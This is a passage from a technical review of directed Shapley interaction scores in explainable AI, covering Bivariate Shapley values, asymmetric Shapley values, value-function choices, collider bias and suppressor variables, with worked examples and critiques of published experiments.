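They also suggest that the theorem makes redundancy nearly transitive when the threshold γ is small but not zero. This doesn't follow, even for a monotone v. The theorem needs a limit on every single change, but the threshold only limits a weighted sum of changes, and the weights can be tiny. With 20 features, a coalition of 10 has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million. A threshold of 0.00001 would then allow a single change of up to 18, which doesn't restrict a probability because a probability can change by at most 1. The groups therefore have to be tested on the model to see if they are interchangeable.

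### Data sets, cost and setup

Masoomi and colleagues tested their method on seven data sets, with a separate model for each:

| Data set | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| COPDGene | activity of 1,077 genes | smoker or not |
| CIFAR10 | 255 patches of a photograph | one of 10 kinds of object |
| MNIST | 196 patches of a handwritten digit | the digit |
| IMDB | up to 400 words of a film review | positive or negative |
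| Census | 12 facts about a person | income above $50,000 |
| Divorce | 54 survey answers | divorced or not |
| Drug | use of six drugs | use of LSD |

They explained 500 test cases per data set, or all of them if there were fewer, and set the redundancy threshold to 0.00001. At that threshold, the redundancy graph generally contained about half of all possible arrows.

Removed features took a fixed value: black for images, a vector of zeros for words, and the neutral answer 3 for the divorce survey. Correlations between genes could therefore affect the scores only through what the model had learned in training.

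There are two ways to estimate the matrix. The first draws random orders in which features join and runs the model just before and just after feature i joins. It adds the change in output to B(i|j) for every feature j that joined earlier, so one pair of model runs contributes to many scores. Since j comes before i in only half of the orders, the estimate needs twice as many samples as an ordinary Shapley value for the same precision.

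The second way adapts KernelSHAP, which runs the model on random coalitions and obtains the scores by regression. For each feature j, the adapted version sets the output to zero for all coalitions without j and repeats the regression. It can reuse the same model runs for every feature, so it is much faster than sampling orders. Explaining one case of the gene model took 5,942 seconds by sampling orders and 36 seconds with the adapted KernelSHAP. The symmetric Shapley interaction index took 2,877 seconds, and the Shapley-Taylor index took more than 31 hours. On reviews, Bivariate Shapley took 207 seconds by sampling orders and 1.9 seconds with the adapted KernelSHAP.

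### What the masking tests show

Each test masks some features by setting them to their fixed values, then measures what Masoomi and colleagues call post-hoc accuracy. This must be how often the model keeps its original prediction, because it reaches 100% on reviews even though the model classifies only 88.1% of them correctly.

In the first test, they masked random members of each group of mutually redundant features until only one was left. This had little effect on the predictions. Groups derived from symmetric interaction indices did worse, and Masoomi and colleagues conclude that direction is critical for finding interchangeable features.

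The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. It applied the same algorithm to the symmetric indices, and that algorithm treats a score near zero as a sign of redundancy. But a symmetric index is zero when two features contribute independently, so neither can replace the other. The index is far from zero when either feature is enough by itself. The algorithm therefore grouped the wrong features. A fair test would have looked for pairs whose symmetric score indicates overlap.

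The second test concerns directional redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues masked either all the sinks of the redundancy graph, which should be dispensable, or all the sources, which should not. These are the results for the sampling version:

| Data set | Share masked (sinks) | Predictions kept | Share masked (sources) | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPDGene | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
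| CIFAR10 | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| MNIST | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| IMDB | 3.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| Census | 23.8% | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Divorce | 22.2% | 100% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Drug | 43.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 48.5% |

The difference in accuracy is hard to interpret because the two conditions mask very different shares of the features. On the gene data, masking the sinks removes about 16 genes, while masking the sources removes all but about 16. Almost any model would do better in the first case, even with 16 genes picked at random. To separate the effect of direction from the effect of the number of features masked, one would have to mask equally many sinks and sources.

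The KernelSHAP version gives another reason for doubt. It masked 86.4% of the genes as sources instead of 98.5%, and 76.3% of the words in reviews instead of 96.5%, yet the share of predictions kept was still exactly 62.7% for genes and 54.0% for reviews. The share was also unchanged on the census, divorce and drug data, which are the other three data sets with only two possible answers. Probably so much of the input was missing that the model gave the same answer in every case, and the share kept is how often that had been its original answer.

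MNIST is the exception. Masking 77.7% of the patches changed no predictions, while masking the other 22.3% left only 13.4% of predictions unchanged, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The number of masked patches can't explain this difference, so the method clearly separated the patches that affect the model's predictions from those that don't.

But this may have been an easy task. The digits are drawn on a black background, and removed patches are also replaced with black. Masking a background patch therefore doesn't change the image, so its score is exactly zero with respect to every other patch. The method may have found mostly background, which is irrelevant rather than redundant. The exception disappears in the KernelSHAP version, which masked only 13.6% of the patches as sinks and 86.4% as sources, perhaps because regression errors raised many exact zeros above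 the tiny threshold.

In the third test, Masoomi and colleagues masked features in order of their PageRank ranking, lowest first, and checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same as more features were masked. On photographs with half of the patches masked, the model kept 93.0% of its predictions, compared with 54.9% when KernelSHAP chose the patches and 32.8% when the Shapley interaction index did.

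However, ordinary Shapley values estimated by sampling scored 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On the other six data sets, the two rankings gave identical results with 10% and with 50% of the features masked. They also tied on all seven data sets in a separate test that removed or inserted the most important features first. The directed graph therefore did not measurably improve the ranking, although it takes longer to compute.

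The transformation of the weights may explain the tie. The scores are changes in a probability, so most are probably close to zero, and ln(1 + eˣ) turns these into weights of about 0.69. The random walk then follows each available arrow with almost equal probability, and a feature's rank depends mainly on the sum of its incoming scores. In that sum, each change v(S+i) − v(S) counts once for every member of S. The sum is therefore a Shapley value with extra weight on the changes where a feature joins a larger set, so it's not surprising that it ranks the features in much the same way.

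All these tests measure which inputs are needed to preserve the model's prediction, not whether one feature affects another in the world. This distinction matters most for the gene data, where Masoomi and colleagues hope the method will help identify how genes interact in smokers and non-smokers. They averaged the matrices within each group and ranked the genes. In both groups, the top-ranked genes included unusually many from a set related to macrophages, immune cells that smoking is known to alter.

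This result is sensible for a model that detects smokers, since it suggests that the model relies on real traces of smoking. But the features here are effects of the outcome, so if one gene makes another redundant in the graph, the two may carry the same trace of smoking without either regulating the other.

### Later work on directed scores

Lu and colleagues compared Bivariate Shapley values with their own directed score on film and business reviews, using two language models, and their score did better in every comparison. For one model, deleting the words that Bivariate Shapley values ranked highest in short film reviews lowered the model's confidence by 0.08 on average. Confidence fell more than twice as much with the best version of Lu and colleagues' score, and slightly more with the Shapley interaction index. But in Masoomi and colleagues' tests on reviews, Bivariate Shapley values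 did far better than that index. The models and implementations differed, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

The most recent proposal comes from Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. They work out the Bivariate Shapley values for the function x1 + x1 · x2² and point out two problems. Let x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, with 0 as the value for a missing feature. The output is 20, of which 2 comes from x1 alone and 18 from the interaction. The scores are

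B(1|2) = ½ · (20 − 0) = 10

B(2|1) = ½ · (20 − 2) = 9

The extra 1 in the first line is half of what x1 contributes by itself, and it would remain even if there were no interaction. Likewise, in the running example with the marginal value function, the arrow from season to temperature has a weight of −25, although the model ignores season and the two features don't interact.

The second problem is that j's own Shapley value under v_j and the scores of all the other features add up to the whole prediction, not to the Shapley value of any feature. For the winter day and the conditional value function, when j is season, season scores −65 and temperature scores +15. These add up to −50, the model's output, while season's Shapley value is −40. The matrix therefore doesn't break down a feature's Shapley value into contributions from other features.

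These objections are serious if the goal is to measure interactions. For finding redundancy, though, the first is an advantage, because a feature that contributes independently would look dispensable if its score were zero. "Directional interaction" is just a poor name for such a score.

Baniecki and colleagues propose a different construction, which starts from any attribution method and measures how feature i's score changes as other features become known. They treat this score as the value function of a new game among the remaining features, and the Shapley value of j in this game is j's influence on i's attribution. The score i gets when it is the only known feature is counted separately as its individual effect. The individual effect and the influences of the other features add up to i's original score.

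The direction of an interaction depends on the attribution method as well as on the model. For the function above, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give individual effects of 2 and 0, but they divide the interaction of 18 differently. The Shapley value assigns 9 to each direction, so the scores are symmetric. With integrated gradients, x1's attribution rises by 6 when x2 becomes known, and x2's rises by 12 when x1 becomes known, because the method divides a product according to its exponents and x2 is squared.

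One application concerns a language model's response to a prompt about a chest scan. The word "pulmonary" gained importance when "embolism" was present, whereas "embolism" would have been more important without "pulmonary". In a larger test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four images into a grid and measured how much of the interaction between words and image patches fell on matching pairs. With four objects, an attention-based method for the image model CLIP scored 0.25, the chance level, and 0.90 when extended with their construction. This is strong evidence that the scores identify the right pairs, but the test doesn't check whether the difference between the two directions means anything.

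Masoomi and colleagues draw an arrow from the feature that is already known to the one whose contribution they measure. Baniecki and colleagues use the opposite arrow for the same Bivariate Shapley value, so readers comparing the two methods need to reverse one set of arrows.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) uses a directed score to find bad replacements for missing words. For instance, replacing "plot" with "script" in "plot is fun but vague" raised a model's confidence that the review was negative from 0.71 to 0.82, so "script" is far from a neutral replacement. The score is the amount by which one word's presence changes the information the other gives about the prediction, minus the first word's average interaction with all other words. For two single words, the first term is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry comes from the averages, which describe each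 word in general rather than the relation between the two.

Other researchers have ignored the direction of interactions and tried to separate redundancy from synergy more clearly. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in random order, much like the sampling version of Bivariate Shapley, and examines how their contributions depend on that order. If two features are redundant, only the one added first contributes. The method summarizes this dependence on a single scale, where 0 means independence and +1 means perfect redundancy.

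In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that a single signed number for each pair of features inevitably mixes what a feature contributes uniquely, what it shares with others and what arises only when features are combined. They estimate these three quantities separately for each feature by masking inputs, without retraining the model. The same objection applies to directed scores, since B(i|j) = 0 can mean that i is irrelevant, that j replaces it or that its effects cancel out.

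No published experiment seems to compare Bivariate Shapley values directly with ASVs or Shapley Flow. Masoomi and colleagues discuss both methods but didn't test them, and Baniecki and colleagues mention ASVs without testing them. Since B(i|j) is half of an ASV with one assumed relation, a comparison on the same value function would mostly test the choice of orders. An informative experiment would need data with a known causal graph and separate checks of whether each method finds the inputs the model needs and whether it credits the features that cause the others.

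## What the direction of a learned interaction means

For the winter day in the running example, the graph of Bivariate Shapley values has an arrow of weight +15 from season to temperature and no arrow back. Season also affects temperature in the real world, so a reader could easily take the arrow for a causal finding. A few lines of algebra using the published definitions are enough to check this reading.

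### Every one-pair assumption at once

Under the single assumption that feature j comes before feature i, the ASV of i equals 2 · B(i|j) if both methods use the same v. The proof starts from the n!/2 orders that remain, each with a weight of 2/n!:

ASV(i) = (2/n!) · Σ over orders π with j before i of ( v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) )

Each term depends only on the set S of features in front of i, and this set always contains j. Exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders put S in front of i. Collecting the terms for each S gives

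ASV(i) = 2 · Σ over S with j and without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S+i) − v(S) ) = 2 · B(i|j)

The ASV of j follows from the same matrix and j's ordinary Shapley value φ(j). One part of φ(j) comes from orders in which i joins first, and this part is B(j|i). The rest comes from orders in which j joins first, and doubling it gives

ASV(j) = 2 · ( φ(j) − B(j|i) )

On the winter day, the conditional Shapley values are −40 for season and −10 for temperature. Together with the two Bivariate Shapley values, they reproduce the ASVs for both possible assumptions:

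| Stated order | ASV of season | ASV of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season before temperature | 2 · (−40 − 0) = −80 | 2 · 15 = +30 |
| Temperature before season | 2 · 0 = 0 | 2 · (−10 − 15) = −50 |

Masoomi and colleagues' largest data set has 1,077 genes, so the matrix contains scores for more than a million statements of the form "gene j comes before gene i". Each statement contradicts the one with the two genes reversed, and an analyst still has to know which statements are true.

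Putting j before i can also change the ASVs of features other than i and j, which the matrix doesn't contain. Assumptions about more than one pair need further scores. If j and k both come before i, one third of all orders remain, and the ASV of i is three times its score when the value function is restricted to coalitions with both j and k. Masoomi and colleagues define scores of this kind, but there would be more than 600 million of them for the gene data.

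### The same arrows for four causal graphs

The direction of an arrow gives no evidence about which assumption is true. The four causal structures that Heskes and colleagues compared share the same conditional value function, so they share every Bivariate Shapley value calculated from it. They also share any other score that uses only the model and the distribution of the data.

An analyst could instead calculate Bivariate Shapley values with the causal value function, which does depend on the graph:

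| Assumed relation | Season → temperature, conditional v | Temperature → season, conditional v | Season → temperature, causal v | Temperature → season, causal v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season affects temperature | +15 | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| Temperature affects season | +15 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| A hidden confounder affects both | +15 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | +15 | 0 | +15 | 0 |

The weights vary here only because the analyst has supplied the graph. Even then, the arrow doesn't reverse when temperature affects season. The model ignores season, so season adds nothing once the temperature is set, whichever causes the other.

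Changing the model does reverse the arrow. Suppose a second model, f(x1, x2) = 100 · x1, uses only season, and the expected season for a given temperature is again 0.8 · x2. On the winter day, v is −100 for season alone, −40 for temperature alone and −100 for both. Temperature adds nothing once season is included, while B(season|temperature) is ½ · (−100 + 40) = −30. The only arrow now runs from temperature to season, although the two are related in the world exactly as before.

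The weight also depends on how the analyst fills in unknown features. With the marginal value function, the original model's arrow from season to temperature has a weight of −25 instead of +15, so the sign changes even though the day and the model are the same.

This matters when comparing published results, because Masoomi and colleagues used fixed values for removed features in their experiments, while Frye and colleagues calculate ASVs with the conditional value function. If the fixed values are the averages, doubling the arrow gives −50 for temperature, while the ASV for "season before temperature" is +30.

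### What the asymmetry compares

The two interaction scores for features i and j both measure changes in the model's output, not an effect of one feature on the other. Subtracting one score from the other shows where the asymmetry between them comes from. Masoomi and colleagues instead explain the asymmetry by saying that feature i may influence j differently than j influences i.

Let T be any set that contains neither i nor j. A coalition that contains j but not i can be written as T+j, so

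B(i|j) = Σ over T of w(T) · ( v(T+i+j) − v(T+j) )

B(j|i) = Σ over T of w(T) · ( v(T+i+j) − v(T+i) )

with the same weight in both lines, w(T) = (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 2)! / n!. The term v(T+i+j), the only one in which both features are present, cancels in the subtraction:

B(i|j) − B(j|i) = Σ over T of w(T) · ( v(T+i) − v(T+j) )

The asymmetry compares what feature i contributes without j to what j contributes without i. With two features, T can only be the empty set, and w(T) is ½. On the winter day, the difference is ½ · (−50 − (−80)) = 15, as expected.

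Since the joint term cancels, a pair of features can interact strongly without any asymmetry, as in XOR. A pair can also have an asymmetry without interacting. For example, take the additive model 3 · x1 + x2, where the features are independent and have mean 0, and explain the case where both are 1. Then v is 3 for the first feature alone, 1 for the second alone and 4 for both.

| Model | Discrete derivative | B(first, given second) | B(second, given first) |
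|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, flips 1 and 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 3 · x1 + x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 · temperature, marginal v | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| 100 · temperature, conditional v | +80 | 0 | +15 |

In the additive model, one arrow is three times as heavy as the other only because one coefficient is three times as large.

For two features, the asymmetry contains no information beyond the ordinary Shapley values. The difference between two Shapley values can be written as a sum of the same terms:

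φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ over T of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · ( v(T+i) − v(T+j) )

When n = 2, the weight in brackets is 1, so B(i|j) − B(j|i) is half the difference between the Shapley values. On the winter day, this is ½ · (−10 + 40) = 15. In the earlier example of a bad review, "worst" had a Shapley value of 0.5 and "surprisingly" had −0.1, so the asymmetry between the two words is ½ · (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3.

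With more features, the weights in the two sums differ by a factor of (|T| + 1)/n, so the asymmetry gives relatively more weight to large coalitions and can disagree with the Shapley values. Suppose there are three features, and i contributes 3 more than j when the third is absent but 2 less than j when it is present. The Shapley value of i is then higher than that of j by ½ · 3 − ½ · 2 = ½, but the asymmetry is 1/6 · 3 − 1/3 · 2 = −1/6, which favors j. Such a disagreement requires a third feature that changes which of the two matters more. Without such a feature, the direction only repeats what the Shapley values already show.

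### Isolating the interaction removes the direction

A Bivariate Shapley value combines an interaction with an individual effect. Each change v(T+i+j) − v(T+j) equals the discrete derivative Δij v(T) plus what i adds to T without j, so

B(i|j) = Σ over T of w(T) · Δij v(T) + Σ over T of w(T) · ( v(T+i) − v(T) )

The first sum is the same for both directions (+40 on the winter day), so all of the asymmetry comes from the individual effects. The second sum is −25 for temperature and −40 for season, which gives the totals of +15 and 0.

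Lu and colleagues designed their asymmetric Shapley interaction value to measure only the interaction. They take what word i adds when j is present and subtract what it would add if j were absent. For two single words, their formula is

A(i|j) = Σ over S with j and without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S+i) − v(S) − v(S−j+i) + v(S−j) )

where S−j is S without j. Writing S as T+j turns the expression in parentheses into

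v(T+i+j) − v(T+j) − v(T+i) + v(T) = Δij v(T)

and the weight into w(T). Exchanging i and j leaves both unchanged, so A(i|j) = A(j|i). The formula is exactly the first sum above, a Bivariate Shapley value without its individual effects. Subtracting those effects is a reasonable way to isolate an interaction, but it also removes the only source of direction. The same is true for groups of words, since Lu and colleagues treat each group as a single player.

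The matrices that Lu and colleagues published are nevertheless asymmetric. For the review "you might not buy the ideas", which a language model classified as negative, the score of "not" in the presence of "might" is 0.044, and the score of "might" in the presence of "not" is 0.015. Lu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that "might" conveys little about the sentiment compared with "not", but both numbers estimate the same quantity.

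Sampling error could produce such a gap. Lu and colleagues used 500 random samples per score and printed the matrices without margins of error. If individual samples have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 would not be unusual. In another review, the scores for "a" and "of" are −0.071 in one direction and +0.001 in the other.

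The method did well in the deletion tests all the same. Lu and colleagues ranked the words with PageRank and used 1,000 film reviews and 100 business reviews with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Their method came in four versions, which filled in missing words differently. Deleting the top 20% of words lowered the model's confidence by these average amounts:

| Reviews and model | Lu and colleagues, best version | Lu and colleagues, padding version | Bivariate Shapley | Shapley interaction index |
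|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, BERT | 0.193 | 0.148 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Film, RoBERTa | 0.429 | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Business, BERT | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Business, RoBERTa | 0.153 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.027 |

The definition has no direction, so these gains are not evidence that direction helps. Part of the advantage comes from how the method fills in missing words. On film reviews with RoBERTa, replacing them with random words gave 0.429, while a neutral padding symbol gave 0.166. Even the padding version beat both other methods in every row, and it's unclear why. Like the Shapley interaction index, the method averages discrete derivatives, but it gives more weight to large coalitions. That may suit language models, which have little context when most of a sentence is missing. A simple check would be to average the two entries for each pair of words and rank the words again.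 If the difference between the two entries is only noise, the results should stay the same or improve.

Other formulas based on v face the same problem. For two features, any score that is a weighted sum of the values of v has the form

a · v(i,j) + b · v(i) + c · v(j) + d · v(none)

If the features don't interact, v(i,j) equals v(i) + v(j) − v(none). For the score to be zero in every such case, b and c must equal −a, and d must equal a. The score is then the discrete derivative multiplied by a, so it is symmetric in i and j. The same argument holds for more features as long as the formula treats them all alike. So a score of this kind can't have a direction if it isolates the interaction.

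Lu's later score is asymmetric only because it subtracts the average interaction of the word already present. If I(i,j) is the symmetric interaction term and a(j) is the average for word j, the score is I(i,j) − a(j) when j is already present and I(i,j) − a(i) when i is, so the two scores differ by a(i) − a(j).

One number per word therefore determines every direction in the graph, so the directions form a ranking of the words. In Lu's example "plot is fun but confusing", if the arrows from "plot" to "fun" and from "fun" to "confusing" are each heavier than their reverses, then the arrow from "plot" to "confusing" must be too, whatever the model does with those two words together.

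The influences that Baniecki and colleagues calculate from attributions are also symmetric if the attribution method is the Shapley value. On the winter day with the conditional value function, season's attribution is −80 when it is the only feature and −40 when temperature is also included, a change of +40. Temperature's attribution changes from −50 to −10 when season is included, also +40. Game theorists call this property balanced contributions, and it holds for every value function v.

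Gradient-based attributions can be asymmetric because they also use the model's slopes, which v doesn't contain. Baniecki and colleagues trained a 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract small integers, then applied their construction to AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backward through the network. In an example that subtracts −5, the minus sign changed the number's attribution by +5.38, while the number changed the minus sign's attribution by −1.95. The direction describes how AttnLRP divides credit within this network.

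### Where directional redundancy is useful

Although the arrows have no causal meaning, redundancy is a real property of how a model uses its inputs. Its meaning is clearest when v is monotone, because B(i|j) = 0 then implies that v(T+i+j) = v(T+j) for every T. Adding j to T+i cannot lower a monotone v, so

v(T+j) ≥ v(T+i)

Whatever else is known, j is worth at least as much as i. If i also makes j redundant, the two sides are equal for every T, so swapping one feature for the other never changes v. The direction means that j can replace i, but i may not be able to replace j. An analyst can verify this by running the model, without knowing what causes what.

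This information is useful for compression, which means keeping a prediction while using fewer inputs. The value function should match the way the inputs will be removed. If the model will receive a fixed placeholder in place of a feature, the feature has to be redundant when that placeholder is used. If a company wants to stop recording a feature and estimate it from the others, the conditional value function is the better choice. Masoomi and colleagues calculate a separate graph for each case, so an analyst would have to check many cases before dropping a feature altogether.

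Grouping redundant features can also make an explanation less cluttered. In Masoomi and colleagues' image examples, pictures with uniform backgrounds contained more redundant patches. A reader can treat these patches as one region without knowing how the photograph was made.

Text is probably the best case for the learned approach, because analysts rarely have a causal graph of the words in a sentence. In "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", both "worst" and "awful" express the writer's opinion, and it makes little sense to ask which word caused the other. The redundancy graph treats the two words alike. If either word is enough for the negative classification, ASVs calculated in reading order would instead give "worst" all the credit the words share and "awful" none, only because "awful" comes later.

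## Explaining the model or explaining the world behind the data

An engineer at a bike-rental company might want to know which data entries led the model to predict 50 rentals fewer than average for the winter day, and a manager might want to know why so few people rent bikes on such a day. The marginal scores of 0 for season and −50 for temperature answer the engineer's question, because the model multiplies season by zero. But they leave out that the day was cold because it was winter, which is part of what the manager wants to know. Much of the dispute over value functions is about which of these questions an explanation should answer.

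### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues answer the engineer's question. They start from the premise that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. This is true even when a model predicts a disease from symptoms that the disease causes, because the model's output is only a number that a program calculates from the inputs.

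They then distinguish the real features of a day or a person from the entries that the program receives. The two normally match, but an analyst can change any entry. Entering "winter" for a day in July leaves the temperature entry as it was. So if an intervention sets the inputs in S, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

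The right-hand side is the marginal value function. It requires no causal graph of the features, only the knowledge that the inputs cause the output.

The remaining premise is that v(S) should measure the effect of such an intervention. Janzing and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the conditional value function can give credit to an input the model ignores. In their view, researchers who estimate the conditional expectation more accurately, as Aas and colleagues do, are estimating the wrong quantity.

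Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and on smartphone motion data. For the motion data, they drew four of the 561 features at random, fitted a model that predicts one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal scores were closer to the correct ones than the conditional scores. However, they defined the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The marginal scores could be wrong only through estimation error, so the experiments can't show that this definition is right.

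Heskes and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the separation between real features and inputs. They want to explain the prediction for a real day, on which a change of season would also change the temperature. In their view, marginal values give too little credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other features. Frye and colleagues describe the marginal approach as explaining the prediction process, whereas their own method includes causal structure in the data. Both groups address the manager's question, so their replies don't refute the marginal answer to the engineer's question.

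Frye and colleagues' complaint about impossible inputs is different, because it also applies to explanations of the model. In their census experiment, marginal values suggested that the network relied more on marital status than on relationship, a feature that records roles such as husband. The two features are so closely correlated that their conditional values were equal. The marginal difference may reflect how the network works, but some of it may come from impossible combinations, such as a never-married husband. An engineer worried about badly filled-in forms would want to know how the network handles those combinations, but they are a distraction for someone who wants to know how it treats actual people.

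### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. Being "true to the model" favors marginal values, while being "true to the data" favors conditional ones. They illustrate each purpose with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

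This result follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly its marginal score. Ranking features by marginal score therefore puts the largest reductions first. The test also changes only the entries in an application. A real applicant who takes a second job to earn more may change other features too, and a lower predicted risk doesn't mean the applicant has become more likely to repay.

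For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional scores also give weight to relevant genes that the model happened to leave out.

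The conditional calculation took six hours to prepare. Chen and colleagues got similarly good results within seconds using marginal scores with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. A researcher who wants an explanation that is true to the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

The experiment is weaker evidence about finding causes than it seems, because in the simulation the genes cause the drug response and never the reverse. Many medical features, such as symptoms and test results, are effects of the condition that a model predicts. A high conditional score then can't distinguish a cause from an effect, and even a feature unrelated to the condition can receive one.

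### A large breakfast as evidence against diabetes

In Martin and Haufe's example of a blood glucose test after breakfast, the size of the breakfast is such an unrelated feature. Their full formula for the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

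Take a patient with C = 100 and G = 135, and a model that returns the exact probability of diabetes given the features it knows:

| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Carbohydrates | 0.15 |
| Glucose | 0.37 |
| Carbohydrates and glucose | 0.003 |

The breakfast alone doesn't change the probability. If we know only the glucose, a reading of 135 is suspicious, because the average is 109 for healthy patients and 149 for diabetic ones. But after such a large breakfast, the average is 125 for healthy patients and 165 for diabetic ones, so 135 is reassuring.

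With these numbers as the conditional value function, the Shapley values are

carbohydrates: ½ · (0.15 − 0.15) + ½ · (0.003 − 0.37) = −0.18

glucose: ½ · (0.37 − 0.15) + ½ · (0.003 − 0.15) = +0.04

A reader could easily take the −0.18 to mean that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast protects against diabetes.

The whole score comes from the order in which glucose joins first, so it equals the Bivariate Shapley value B(carbohydrates|glucose). In the directed graph that Masoomi and colleagues propose, this would be an arrow of weight −0.18 from glucose to carbohydrates, but the causal arrow runs from carbohydrates to glucose. The learned arrow measures collider bias, the association created by holding a collider such as glucose fixed. The graph would also have a learned arrow from carbohydrates to glucose, with a weight of only −0.07.

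Other Shapley-based methods give this patient quite different scores:

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.18 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| Marginal | −0.32 | +0.17 | −0.15 |
| Causal | −0.28 | +0.13 | −0.15 |
| Asymmetric, carbohydrates first | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Marginal and causal Shapley values make the breakfast look even more protective, because the collider effect is also part of the model itself. For the formula above, the exact probability is

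P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 · G − 0.16 · C − 43.7)

where σ converts log odds into a probability. The model has to subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so carbohydrates get a negative weight. When only glucose is known, both value functions combine the reading of 135 with breakfasts from all patients, which gives an average output of 0.56. Adding the actual breakfast then lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.003.

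Martin and Haufe also consider do-Shapley values, which are 0 for both features because neither a breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes in this example. These values are correct for someone looking for causes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative.

### Suppressors

Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor here, because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from the glucose reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more ordinary example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model has to adjust for age to use blood pressure correctly. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

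Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. In their example, the first feature is the class, −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s1. The second is pure noise with standard deviation s2, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The marginal Shapley value of the second feature under the best linear classifier is

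φ(2) = −α · c · (s1/s2) · x2

where α is a positive scaling factor. Unless x2 happens to be 0, the score is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. The conditional Shapley value is generally nonzero too, and it also depends on the value of the first feature. Wilming and colleagues found the same problem with integrated gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model around the case being explained.

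An analyst can't avoid the problem by looking only at the highest-ranked features. If the feature that contains all the information about the class is much noisier than the suppressor, the classifier can give the suppressor more than twice as much weight.

Deletion tests don't reveal this problem either. Removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a method that ranks the suppressor highly scores well. The deletion and masking experiments on directed interaction scores have the same limitation.

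Some methods, such as Pattern and FIRM, give the suppressor a score of zero in this example. Pattern measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, while FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the feature. Both examine one feature at a time, so they can miss interactions. In XOR, they would give zero to both coin flips.

It isn't clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. In the simulations from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP and several other methods wrongly assigned importance to suppressors, but the paper describes the size of the effect in real applications as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

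### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe try to remove collider bias without giving up on combinations of features. Their causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, treat the feature being scored differently from the features already in the coalition, which they call its context. The method observes the feature but sets the context by intervention. The contribution of feature i in the context S is

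E[Y | x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and the cc-Shapley value averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights.

The cc-Shapley method scores carbohydrates in the context of glucose as if someone had forced the patient's glucose to 135. Forcing it deletes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes into glucose, so we can no longer infer anything about either from the value of 135. The size of the breakfast then doesn't change the probability of diabetes, and carbohydrates get a score of 0 in this context. They also get 0 with no context, so their cc-Shapley value is 0.

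For glucose in the context of carbohydrates, setting the breakfast gives the same result as observing it, because nothing in the graph affects breakfast. Glucose therefore keeps its conditional score of +0.04. The size of the breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose reading, but glucose's score includes that contribution.

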